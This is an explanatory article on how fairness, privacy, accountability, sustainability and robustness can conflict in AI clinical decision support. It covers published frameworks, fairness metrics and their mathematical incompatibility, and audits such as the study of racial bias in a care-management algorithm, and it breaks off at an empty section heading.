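# Fairness, privacy, accountability, sustainability and robustness as joint requirements for AI in clinical decision support

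## What is clinical decision support, and what do the five requirements ask of it?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician predictions, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. Developers have worked on it since the 1970s. The oldest kind checks a prescription against a list of rules. Newer kinds estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on a scan or draft an answer to a doctor's question. Because the output can change a patient's treatment, ethics guidelines and laws set conditions on such software, among them fairness, privacy, accountability, sustainability and robustness. A hospital has to meet all five in one system, with one set of patient records and one budget, and work on one requirement can undo work on another.

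### From drug alerts to language models

Software counts as CDS when its output concerns one patient and reaches someone who has a decision to make. A medical textbook on a screen does not qualify, and neither does a chart of last month's admissions. The main division is between systems that apply rules written by people and systems that learn patterns from data. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption*, an overview of reviews, uses the same division.

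A rule has the form "if the patient is a child and the dose is above this limit, then warn". An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai applies rules of this type to its outpatient and emergency prescriptions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed its 2024 records in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The software flagged 123,914 of about 2.56 million prescriptions (4.84%), and a third of those flagged never went out. Doctors were free to ignore a "reminder", and 99% of prescriptions with that flag went ahead. A "warning" required the doctor to revise the prescription or write down a reason, and 54% of those prescriptions did not go ahead. A "mandatory" alert required the doctor to revise the prescription, and 97% of those did not go ahead. The study was observational, and the hospital presumably kept the mandatory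 level for the errors it thought worst, so the level of the alert may not explain the whole difference.

A risk model turns a patient's data into a score. Some scores involve no machine learning. One is NEWS2, which experts built from vital signs alone and which hospitals across NHS England use to detect deterioration. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2 produces many false positives. The Epic Deterioration Index, from Epic Systems, the leading American vendor of electronic health records, is a learned model that predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven external tests of the index, covering 542,983 hospital stays, and found an area under the ROC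 curve (AUROC) of 0.79. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A hospital still has to choose the score that triggers an alert. In the largest of the seven tests, alerting at a score of 41 identified half of the patients who deteriorated, but only about 6 in 100 alerts were correct. Alerting at 54 raised that to about 14 in 100 but identified only a quarter of those patients.

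Image readers also learn from past cases, but they work on X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. A typical one looks for bleeding on a head CT and moves a suspicious scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images, based on a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals.

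Language-model assistants take in free text and return free text, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a summary of a chart. A third of the hospitals in the same survey used generative AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses. Such a summary is a borderline case of CDS because it recommends nothing, but the incoming nurse acts on it, and an omission can mislead her as badly as a wrong alert. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent output can leave out critical alternatives, build on a false premise or sound more certain than it should. Free text is also harder to score than a risk estimate, which a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. A summary can lack a crucial fact even if every sentence in it is accurate.

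Figures for "AI-based CDS" therefore need careful interpretation. The meta-analysis *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, for example, covers only learned prediction tools, not rule systems or conversational assistants.

### Who builds it, who uses it and who bears its errors

Most hospitals use AI from several developers at once. Among American hospitals with predictive AI, Richwine and colleagues found that 74% had some from the vendor of their record system, 68% had some from other companies and 55% had developed some themselves. For generative AI, the figures were 85% for other companies, 61% for the record vendor and 29% for in-house systems. Most of these in-house systems are probably commercial models that the hospital has adjusted. The care of a patient on a single ward may therefore involve products from three or four developers,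 none of whom has seen them used together.

The developer may also know little about the ward where the model is used. Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals, then offers them to the rest, either unchanged or adjusted to local data. The doctors, nurses and pharmacists who receive the output know the patients but usually cannot inspect the model.

When the software misses something, the patient suffers the consequences. Patel and colleagues point out that false alarms also harm patients, through needless tests, needless antibiotics and avoidable transfers to intensive care. False alarms distract staff as well. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians can override more than 90% of medication alerts, and that overriding becomes a habit that carries over to correct alerts. A false alarm for one patient can therefore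 lead clinicians to miss a correct warning for another. The company that built the model bears none of this harm unless a court or a contract holds it responsible.

### Where the requirements come from

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are the usual starting point. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the Commission had appointed, presented them on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. They rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can get an explanation of what a system does and why. From these the group derived seven requirements:

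- fairness, which includes respect for diversity and a ban on discrimination
- privacy, along with careful management of data
- accountability
- robustness, which includes safety
- the well-being of society and the environment
- transparency
- human oversight, which includes people's freedom to make their own decisions

In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers and users. Later projects have turned the requirements into tasks for a hospital or a software team.

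Fairness, privacy, accountability and robustness each correspond to one item on the list, and sustainability corresponds to part of another, the well-being of society and the environment. The remaining two items, transparency and human oversight, matter here mostly because they support the five requirements. Nobody can audit a recommendation without a record of the data and model version behind it. Doctors also need to be told which types of patient were missing from the model's training data so that they can discount its scores for those patients. Human oversight limits the damage from an unfair or fragile model because clinicians can reject its bad recommendations. But they need time to review them, and a clinician who dismisses nine in ten alerts by reflex provides little oversight.

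Other ways of counting the requirements are also reasonable. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists six, including transparency and human oversight, and treats sustainability as one of several overarching aspects that underpin them. The principles behind the lists are much the same, and where to draw the lines between requirements is largely a matter of convention.

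### The five requirements

Fairness means that a system does not serve some groups of patients worse than others for reasons unrelated to their medical needs. Groups may differ by sex, age, ethnic origin, income or disability, and a system can fail one of them without anyone intending it. A fairness check would stop a hospital from relying on a model for predicting patient deterioration that misses one group's emergencies far more often than another's.

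Privacy means that patients' information reaches only those with a legitimate reason to have it, and that they use it only for legitimate purposes. This covers both the records and any model trained on them, because a model can retain traces of its training data. For example, an outsider should not be able to probe a hospital's model and work out that a particular person was a patient at its HIV clinic.

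Accountability means that identifiable people answer for what a system does. *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) breaks it into audits, the management of risks to patients, and redress, meaning a way to correct a wrong diagnosis or recommendation quickly. The Shanghai hospital offers a small example of why rules need an owner. In early 2024 its software flagged between two and four wrong doses a month of mometasone, a nasal spray. In April the pharmacists revised the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Prescribing habits can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks. More likely the old rule had let these doses through, and it would have gone on doing so had nobody had the job of reviewing it. (The case is also a reason not to read the 4.84% as an error rate. It counts what the rules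 object to, and the rules change.)

Robustness means that a system keeps working when patients, equipment or working habits differ from those in its training data, and that it withstands faulty input and deliberate tampering. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but Patel and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.65 when they pooled three outside studies with 922,754 patients. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.72 down to 0.54, which is barely better than chance. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures without testing the model itself could have had results at either end of that range.

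Sustainability, in the environmental sense, concerns the energy and hardware a system uses and the carbon it emits, from training through daily use to disposal of the machines. It also matters clinically, though less obviously than the other four requirements. For example, a hospital might install an image reader that needs more computing power than the hospital can keep paying for, then switch it off a year later, after the radiologists have rearranged their work around it.

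The Expert Group's wording also gives sustainability a social sense, in which AI should benefit everyone, including future generations. That includes access to AI, which is uneven. Richwine and colleagues found that American hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were about 6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those in better-off areas, after adjusting for other characteristics. The social and environmental aims can conflict. For example, extending an energy-intensive model to every rural clinic would widen access but harm the environment. From here on, sustainability means environmental sustainability unless otherwise stated. Keeping a model accurate over the years, which some people also call sustainability, belongs under robustness.

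### How an average can hide a gap

An invented example shows how to measure such failures. A hospital tests a deterioration model on 10,000 admissions, 9,000 of them in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 10% of patients deteriorate.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 720 | 70 | 790 |
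| Of these, missed | 180 | 30 | 210 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| Patients who stay stable | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Of these, flagged (false alarms) | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags. Many papers report specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. A subgroup gap is the difference in such a measure between two groups, so the gap in sensitivity here is 10 percentage points.

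The gap between the groups is not visible in the overall sensitivity of 79%, because group A supplies nine tenths of the cases. Even if the model missed every case in group B, overall sensitivity would still be 72%. The raw counts are also misleading. The model misses 180 patients in A and only 30 in B, but a patient who deteriorates has a 30% risk of going unnoticed in B, against 20% in A. A comparison of false positive rates alone would show no gap.

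Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. With 100 cases in group B, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, so the real gap could be close to nothing or nearly twice as large as it looks. Small numbers also make it harder to check calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 15 in 100 of the patients it assigns a 15% risk should have the outcome. For a precise check, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 200 patients without the outcome and at least 200 with it, which is twice as many cases as group B has.

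The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how common the condition is, so a model with a respectable sensitivity and false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. In the example, 790 of the model's 1,690 alerts are right, or 47%. If 1% of patients deteriorated instead of 10%, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would yield 79 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so about 7 in 100 would be right.

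To find out whether the gap is real, the hospital would need to record which group each patient belongs to and get data on more patients from group B, perhaps from other hospitals. Both steps expose more sensitive information to more people, so checking for unfairness reduces privacy. Two requirements conflict when a hospital cannot do better on one without doing worse on the other, given the data, methods and money it has. If another method would find the gap without the extra exposure, the two requirements do not conflict, and the hospital should use that method.

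## How are the five requirements built into one pipeline?

Developers and hospitals can work on each requirement only at certain points in a system's life. For example, a hospital that never recorded its patients' ethnicity cannot later compare results by ethnicity, and nobody can count ignored alerts until the system issues alerts. Several groups have therefore published frameworks that assign tasks to the stages of the pipeline, from choosing a clinical problem to retiring the system.

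*A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues) contains numbered requirements with priorities and roles. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 recommendations that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on after two years of surveys and meetings. *A Development Framework for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Health* (de-Manuel-Vicente, Fernández-Narro and colleagues, 2024), from a group in Valencia, supplies working code. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American alliance that includes clinicians, technology companies and patient advocates, released its *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) as a draft for public comment. The guide covers buying a system as well as building one.

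### Choosing the problem and the data

Work starts with a written statement of what the software is for, who will use it and on which patients. For a deterioration model, the statement would specify the wards, how early a warning has to come and how many false alarms the nurses can handle. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues treat agreement between clinicians and developers on these performance targets as part of robustness. Lekadir and colleagues add a list of what could vary in use, such as equipment and recording habits, and a list of likely sources of bias.

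Accountability at this stage means assigning a named person to each role. CHAI recommends a "business owner", usually a clinician for clinical tools, who explains why the hospital needs the system and is the first contact for risks once it is running. A technology owner maintains the system, and an executive sponsor ties it to the hospital's priorities and resources. If the hospital is buying the system, the team should also find out whether the vendor will receive patient data and what it may do with them. Sustainability is easiest to address now, because the team can still decide that a simple score like NEWS2 is good enough.

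Hospitals have more to do at the data stage than at most others, since they hold the records. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues make the hospital responsible for removing patients' identities or replacing them with codes, deciding who has access, and ensuring that the data reflect the real mix of patients. The main product is a description of the dataset, covering where the records came from, who labelled them and what is missing. Developers check the records for errors and signs of tampering.

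Cleaning a dataset by dropping incomplete records reduces a group's share of the data if its records are incomplete more often than those of other groups. Collecting less data helps protect privacy and reduces the energy used for storage, but it can leave too few patients from small groups to test the model on.

### Training and validation

Training is mostly the developer's job. The developer works in a secure environment or, if the records are in several hospitals, considers federated learning, in which the hospitals exchange model updates and keep the records in place. Clinicians can remove inputs that have no medical meaning, such as the make of a scanner, so that the model does not come to depend on them. To help a small group of patients, the developer can give them more weight in training. The developer can save energy by starting from an existing model and limiting trial runs. A version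 history lets the team go back to the last stable release and shows which version produced a disputed recommendation.

A hospital bases its decision on the validation results: sensitivity and false positive rate with margins of error, the same figures for each patient group, and a calibration check. Lekadir and colleagues highly recommend testing on data from a different source than the training data, and testing at each hospital before use. To test privacy, the developer can try a membership inference attack, which uses the model's output to try to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. The validation report should also include energy use.

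CHAI adds a "silent" evaluation, in which the software runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. The team then compares the predictions with what happens. This can reveal faults in the live data feed without putting anyone at risk. Because staff do not see the output, a trial is still needed to test whether clinicians make better decisions with the software. Such trials are rare. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues cite a review in which only about 17% of AI systems for heart disease had been through a randomised trial.

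The frameworks differ on who should do the checking. CHAI calls for an independent review at four points, because developers may have a commercial interest in a good result and can overlook their own mistakes. The FUTURE-AI experts considered recommending that third parties run the clinical evaluation, but dropped the idea as impractical at scale, especially where resources are short. Because they objected only to its practicality, a large hospital has little reason to go without outside review.

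### Use, monitoring and withdrawal

The hospital first pilots the software on a few wards. Before the pilot starts, staff need training, a way to overrule the software and a short leaflet on its purpose, risks and known biases. Lekadir and colleagues also recommend logging what the software predicted and what the clinician decided, in a way that protects privacy. The hospital and the developer should agree in advance who is responsible for which errors. The choice of hardware and data centre at this stage largely determines how much energy each prediction will use.

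Monitoring means repeating the validation measurements on new patients, for instance once a year, with results broken down by group. Developers report any drift, meaning a change over time in the patients or in the model's performance. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues also ask clinicians and hospitals to document changes in their own decision-making. For example, if nurses start measuring vital signs more often in patients whom the model flags, the model's inputs change even though the patients are the same.

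Withdrawal gets the least attention. CHAI's guide recommends that each audit end in a decision to keep, refine or retire the system, but none of the 59 items that Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues tabulate under the five requirements deals with retirement. Someone needs the authority to switch the system off, and the ward needs a way to work without it. Privacy is a reason to delete the stored patient data, but a patient who complains two years later will need the logs. The hospital should also check whether any group of patients depended on the tool more than others, and reuse the hardware if it can.

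### Why early choices limit later repairs

The choice of which outcome a model predicts comes early and has lasting effects. Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who need intensive care and trains its model on who was transferred there. Staff may have overlooked some patients who needed intensive care, so they were never transferred. Suppose also that staff overlooked more of these patients in group B.

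| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed intensive care | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, transferred | 90 | 60 |
| Transferred patients whom the model flags | 72 | 48 |
| Sensitivity measured on transfers | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity measured on need, if the model also misses the patients whom staff overlooked | 72% | 48% |

A fairness test on the hospital's records would find no gap, although the true gap is 24 percentage points. Adjusting the alert threshold for each group would not help, because the developer would use the same records to set the thresholds. The developer would need to go back and redefine the outcome, for example by having clinicians review a sample of charts from both groups.

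Gaps in the data are just as hard to repair. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues point out that correcting for unfairness, either during training or in the finished model's output, requires data on sensitive characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. If nobody collected those data, neither method is available in its usual form. Giving more weight to a small group of, say, 100 patients increases their influence on the model but adds no information about the kinds of patient who are not among them. For privacy, the framework's consent mechanism lets patients keep their data out of future training but does not change a model already trained on those data.

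Later stages still matter because some faults appear only in use. CHAI's guide therefore lets a team return from assessment to design. But redesigning the system requires new labels, new training and another round of tests, so a hospital that has already paid for it may settle for a warning in the leaflet.

### Which requirements get priority

Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues rate each item as something a developer "must", "should" or "could" do. Counting the ratings gives a rough picture of their priorities.

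| Requirement | Items | Must | Should | Could or would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 14 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Privacy | 17 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Fairness | 14 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Accountability | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Sustainability | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The figure for robustness is slightly too high because one of its five "must" items, on withdrawing consent, looks like a copying error. It nearly repeats an item from the table on human oversight, where the rating is only "should". The other four are defences against tampered data, a way to return to the last stable version, detection of faulty input and the agreed performance targets. The three "must" items for privacy are a secure environment for training and testing, compliance with data protection law, and anonymised or otherwise protected data. The counts are crude, since a single item such as compliance with the law can contain dozens of duties.

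The only "must" for fairness is that clinical experts identify the sensitive characteristics. A developer could meet it by listing them, without ever comparing the model's sensitivity between groups. Checking the data for bias is a "should", and correcting bias during or after training is a "could". Caution about correction is reasonable, because an imbalance in medical data often reflects a real difference in how common a disease is, but this doesn't justify making the check optional.

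None of the sustainability items is rated "must". The authors worry that reducing the carbon footprint could lower diagnostic accuracy, and they ask for simpler models only where accuracy stays satisfactory. They discuss trade-offs between the requirements at length, but the item on keeping privacy measures from seriously degrading a model's performance is the only one in the privacy table rated "would", the lowest rating there.

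The framework also assigns roles to patients, clinicians, healthcare providers, regulators and developers. Each can be responsible for an item, be affected by it, use it, monitor it, contribute to it or be informed about it. Developers are responsible for 49 of the 59 items and regulators for none. This suits a hospital that commissions its own model better than one that buys a finished product, whose developer may have no contact with the ward. Developers are also responsible for remedies after harm, although an injured patient will normally turn to the hospital first. The human oversight table lists patients as responsible for the mechanism through which they control their own data, even though no patient could build or maintain it.

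FUTURE-AI's six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability, so only two of the five requirements appear by name. Accountability comes under traceability. Privacy is one of seven "general" recommendations, which the group added after its first survey, but it has the higher of two ratings for both research tools and tools in clinical use. No recommendation is specifically about energy or carbon; the closest is a general one on social and societal issues, which has the lower rating.

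All three robustness recommendations have the top rating. For fairness, the experts highly recommend evaluating bias in any tool meant for patients, a stronger position than that of Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues, but they give only the lower rating to collecting the personal characteristics that such an evaluation needs. These ratings probably deserve more weight than those in the design framework, whose authors assigned their own. Fewer than 5% of the FUTURE-AI members disagreed with any recommendation in the final vote, though this consensus is not evidence that the recommendations work.

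### What code and checklists leave out

The Valencia group turned part of the European Commission's list into Python notebooks, which are documents that combine explanations with runnable code. The notebooks cover privacy, fairness, transparency and robustness, in that order. The code fills in missing values, tests for differences between groups, rebalances the data and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. De-Manuel-Vicente and colleagues tried the code on two public datasets. One has 101,768 hospital stays of American patients with diabetes and is used to predict readmission. The other has 1,190 records of patients tested for heart disease.

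The trial showed that the code runs on quite different data with some human supervision, but no clinician used the resulting models. Under the checklist, the developer chooses one sensitive characteristic to balance, which was race for the diabetes data and sex for the heart data. Balancing only one could miss a gap that affects only a combination of characteristics. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues cite a model that predicted heart failure from electrocardiograms and did markedly worse for young Black women than for other groups.

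The group left accountability and environmental well-being to future work because, it said, they have less direct technical solutions. The newer code library in *FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026) also lacks modules for accountability and sustainability, though it has them for fairness, federated learning and explanation. The lack of an accountability module is understandable, because a program can keep a log but people have to appoint someone to read it. Leaving out sustainability is less understandable, since a developer can measure a program's energy use with a few lines of code.

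CHAI's guide is strong at naming owners and decision points, where the code is weak. Of the guide's five themes, one is fairness, one combines privacy with security, and one combines accountability with transparency. Robustness is covered mainly under usefulness. The guide expressly excludes environmental impact, leaving it for possible future work.

CHAI has since worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Under their joint guidance, summarised in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), hospitals should ask vendors for data on bias and for model cards (short descriptions of a model's purpose, data and limits), test models on local data and audit them regularly for bias. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the Commission now offers a voluntary certificate for hospitals with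 suitable governance, safeguards, monitoring and training. In *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, Hughes (2026) reported in August that Hackensack was the first to earn it. The certificate covers the hospital, not its software, so a certified hospital can still have an unfair model.

### A checklist in practice: the Parkinson's project

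AI-PROGNOSIS, a European research project, is developing models that estimate a person's risk of Parkinson's disease, its likely progression and their response to medication. Its data include clinical records and readings from wearable devices. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project applied the Expert Group's self-assessment checklist (ALTAI). The team assigned the checklist's seven requirements to six stages of its work and asked ten of its own developers and data scientists how much each topic mattered.

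The ten raters scored 19 topics from 1 to 3, or 0 if a topic seemed unrelated to the project. The team left out the zeros, averaged the rest and multiplied by 10/3, so any topic that someone considered relevant could score no lower than 3.3 out of 10. Accuracy, privacy and the ability to audit the system were among the topics that scored between 7.1 and 8.4. Avoiding bias was in the next band, between 6.0 and 6.8, and effects on society scored 4.7. Environmental well-being scored zero, meaning none of the ten thought it relevant. The article still describes monitoring computing demands as part of the project's governance, but it reports no energy figures.

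Saad and colleagues credit the ALTAI checklist with starting early discussions that influenced the system's design. These covered what should happen when the system fails, whether patients with different abilities could use the interface, and the ethics of giving people a risk score for an incurable disease. The project also tested its models against manipulated input, designed the interface with patients and clinicians, and set up an internal ethics board. But Saad and colleagues attribute several new practices, including numerical checks at each stage and governance routines, to the practical demands of the work rather than to the checklist. With no comparison project, they could not show how much the checklist had changed, or whether it had made the models safer or fairer. The survey also left out patients, carers and clinicians, who might have ranked the topics differently.

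The checklist helped least with fairness. The team balanced its data by age, sex and severity of disease, and clinicians looked for inputs that might stand in for a sensitive characteristic. But data protection law and ethics rules prohibited or discouraged collecting data on race, ethnic origin and socioeconomic status, so the team could not check whether the models worked equally well across those groups.

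## How is unfairness measured, and can it be found without sensitive patient data?

Even with data on ethnic origin, the AI-PROGNOSIS team would have had to decide which results to compare between groups, because researchers use several fairness measures and a model that passes one can fail another.

### What each measure compares

The measures all start from four counts. True positives (TP) are ill patients whom the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients whom it misses. False positives (FP) are healthy patients whom it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients whom it does not flag. "Healthy" here means only that the patient does not have the condition the model is looking for.

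| Measure | Figure that must match between groups | Meaning for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates ("demographic parity") | (TP + FP) / all patients | The model flags the same share of each group |
| Equal sensitivity ("equal opportunity") | TP / (TP + FN) | An ill patient is equally likely to get an alert in each group |
| Equal error rates ("equalised odds") | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | The same, and a healthy patient is equally likely to get a false alarm |
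| Equal predictive value ("predictive parity") | TP / (TP + FP) | An alert is equally likely to be right in each group |
| Equal calibration | Share of patients with risk score s who are ill, for every s | A score of 15% means the same risk in each group |

Equal selection rates make little sense for most diagnostic tools. For example, a breast cancer model would have to flag the same share of men as of women. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* reports that clinical researchers mostly use equal sensitivity or equal error rates, and treats the choice of measure as a matter of policy. *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a review of 20 studies of models built on health records, found that 12 studies used fairness measures. Nine of those compared error rates, three compared selection rates and one compared calibration.

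The right measure of unfairness depends on what happens after an alert. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clinical risk models, prioritizes missed cases for both hospital readmission and sepsis, on the grounds that a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. For sepsis, it compares missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. Without a fixed rate, a developer could close the gap between patient groups by flagging nearly everyone.

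*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, an audit of models in Maryland and Florida, shows why unfairness is hard to measure. In both states, Black and low-income patients had higher false positive rates, while white and higher-income patients had more missed cases. For Black patients, a false positive would mean extra help if the flag prompts a nurse's phone call after discharge, but needless days in hospital if it delays discharge. Which model was fairest also depended on the measure. In Florida, the LACE score had the smallest racial gap in missed cases, but a modified version of the HOSPITAL score had the smallest gap in false positives.

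### Why the measures conflict

When a disease is more common in one group than in another, no realistic model can satisfy all these measures at once, apart from special cases. Let p be the share of a group who have the disease, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged patients who are ill. The false positive rate (FPR) is then fixed:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

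The formula comes from counting patients. Among N patients, pN are ill, and the model flags a share of these ill patients equal to its sensitivity. For each correct alert, there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false alerts by the (1−p)N healthy patients gives the false positive rate. In the invented example below, both groups have a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 80%.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
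|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

A healthy patient in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in group A, although an alert is equally reliable in both groups. The developer could instead set the false positive rate at 10% in both groups and keep the sensitivity at 80%. An alert would then be right 47% of the time in group A and 67% of the time in group B, so a doctor who treated all alerts alike would overestimate the risk in group A or underestimate it in group B. If the developer equalised selection rates instead, so that the model flagged only 16% of group B, as it does in group A, the model could reach 80% sensitivity in group B only if it made no false alarms there.

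Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. At most cut-offs, a high-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but the error rates differed at every cut-off. A 2016 version of the paper gives the recorded reoffending rates as 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

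Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns the scores themselves, so changing the alert threshold does not help. If a model is well calibrated in a group, the risk scores in that group add up to the number of ill patients. This means that (1−p)x + py = p, where p is the share of patients who are ill, x is the average score of healthy patients and y is the average score of ill ones. If x and y must also be the same in both groups, so that neither ill nor healthy patients get higher scores because of their group, and p differs between the groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

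The conflict can be small in practice. With disease rates of 10% and 11%, the false positive rates in the example would be 8.9% and 9.9%, a difference that few hospitals could detect. The proofs also assume the recorded disease rates are correct. If doctors have underdiagnosed one group, part of the apparent conflict comes from inaccurate records.

*Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction*, a clinical audit from 2026, shows a larger gap. Its model, built on Jordanian health records, had acceptable calibration in both sexes. At a single alert threshold, however, sensitivity was 76% in women and 90% in men, and the false positive rate was 20% in women and 51% in men. The study suggests separate thresholds for the two sexes. A higher threshold for men would reduce their false alarms, but the model would also miss more men at risk. Because the model ranks men less accurately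 (an AUROC of 0.757, against 0.854 for women), probably no threshold would give men results as good as the women's.

Such audits are still uncommon. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that reads fetal scans. Only 11 compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found accuracy gaps of more than 5 percentage points. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support reported an equity analysis.

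### When the outcome itself is biased

A fairness test can miss a bias in the outcome that a model predicts, as in the earlier example of intensive care transfers. The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, a programme that gives people with complex needs extra nursing support and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

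Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. If the score was above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

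The researchers then compared the health of patients with the same score, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same help. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

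The bias came from the developer's choice to predict the cost of care in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses but cost only 12% more. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives some of the reasons the researchers suggested. Black patients are more likely to have low incomes, and poorer patients use less care even when insured, because of the time it takes and the distance to a clinic.

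Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. They found this bias by testing the scores' calibration against health, which the programme was meant to address. An audit that compared scores with costs would have missed most of the bias, because Black and white patients with the same scores had similar costs. The algorithm was biased even though it did not use race, but the researchers needed each patient's race to find the bias. The study covers one hospital and one comparison, and does not show how large the bias was elsewhere.

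### How often group data are missing

Many hospitals and companies lack such data. The Jordanian records did not include ethnicity or socioeconomic status, so the researchers could compare only men and women. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's audit of software for prior authorisation, the process in which an American insurer approves a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. Of 7,166 cases, 86.9% had no information on race or ethnicity, while only 9.2% lacked the patient's sex. This left 757 white patients and 164 others, whom the auditors had to treat as a single group.

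Data on race can also arrive too late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million American adults whose race eventually appeared in the data that primary care practices sent to a national registry, though it appeared late for 73% of them. The study compared racial groups using only the data available immediately after the first quarter of 2018, when race was missing for 41% of the patients in the comparison, and then repeated the comparison with complete data.

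The patients with late data were older and sicker, so the early figures were too low for most conditions and tests. The average error was 2.15 percentage points nationally. Within individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no gap in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed one of more than 5 points.

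Gosciak and colleagues measured differences in diagnoses and tests, not in a model's errors. But an audit of a model would have the same weakness, because it would leave out many older and sicker patients. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that an organisation could exploit the delays to get a more favourable result, for instance by auditing early.

Collecting more data has its own risks. Theft or misuse of patient records can do more harm when the records include ethnic origins and disabilities as well as diagnoses. Patients who have experienced discrimination may also have good reason not to share these details. Developers have therefore looked for ways to audit a model without asking patients which groups they belong to.

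### Where the workarounds fail

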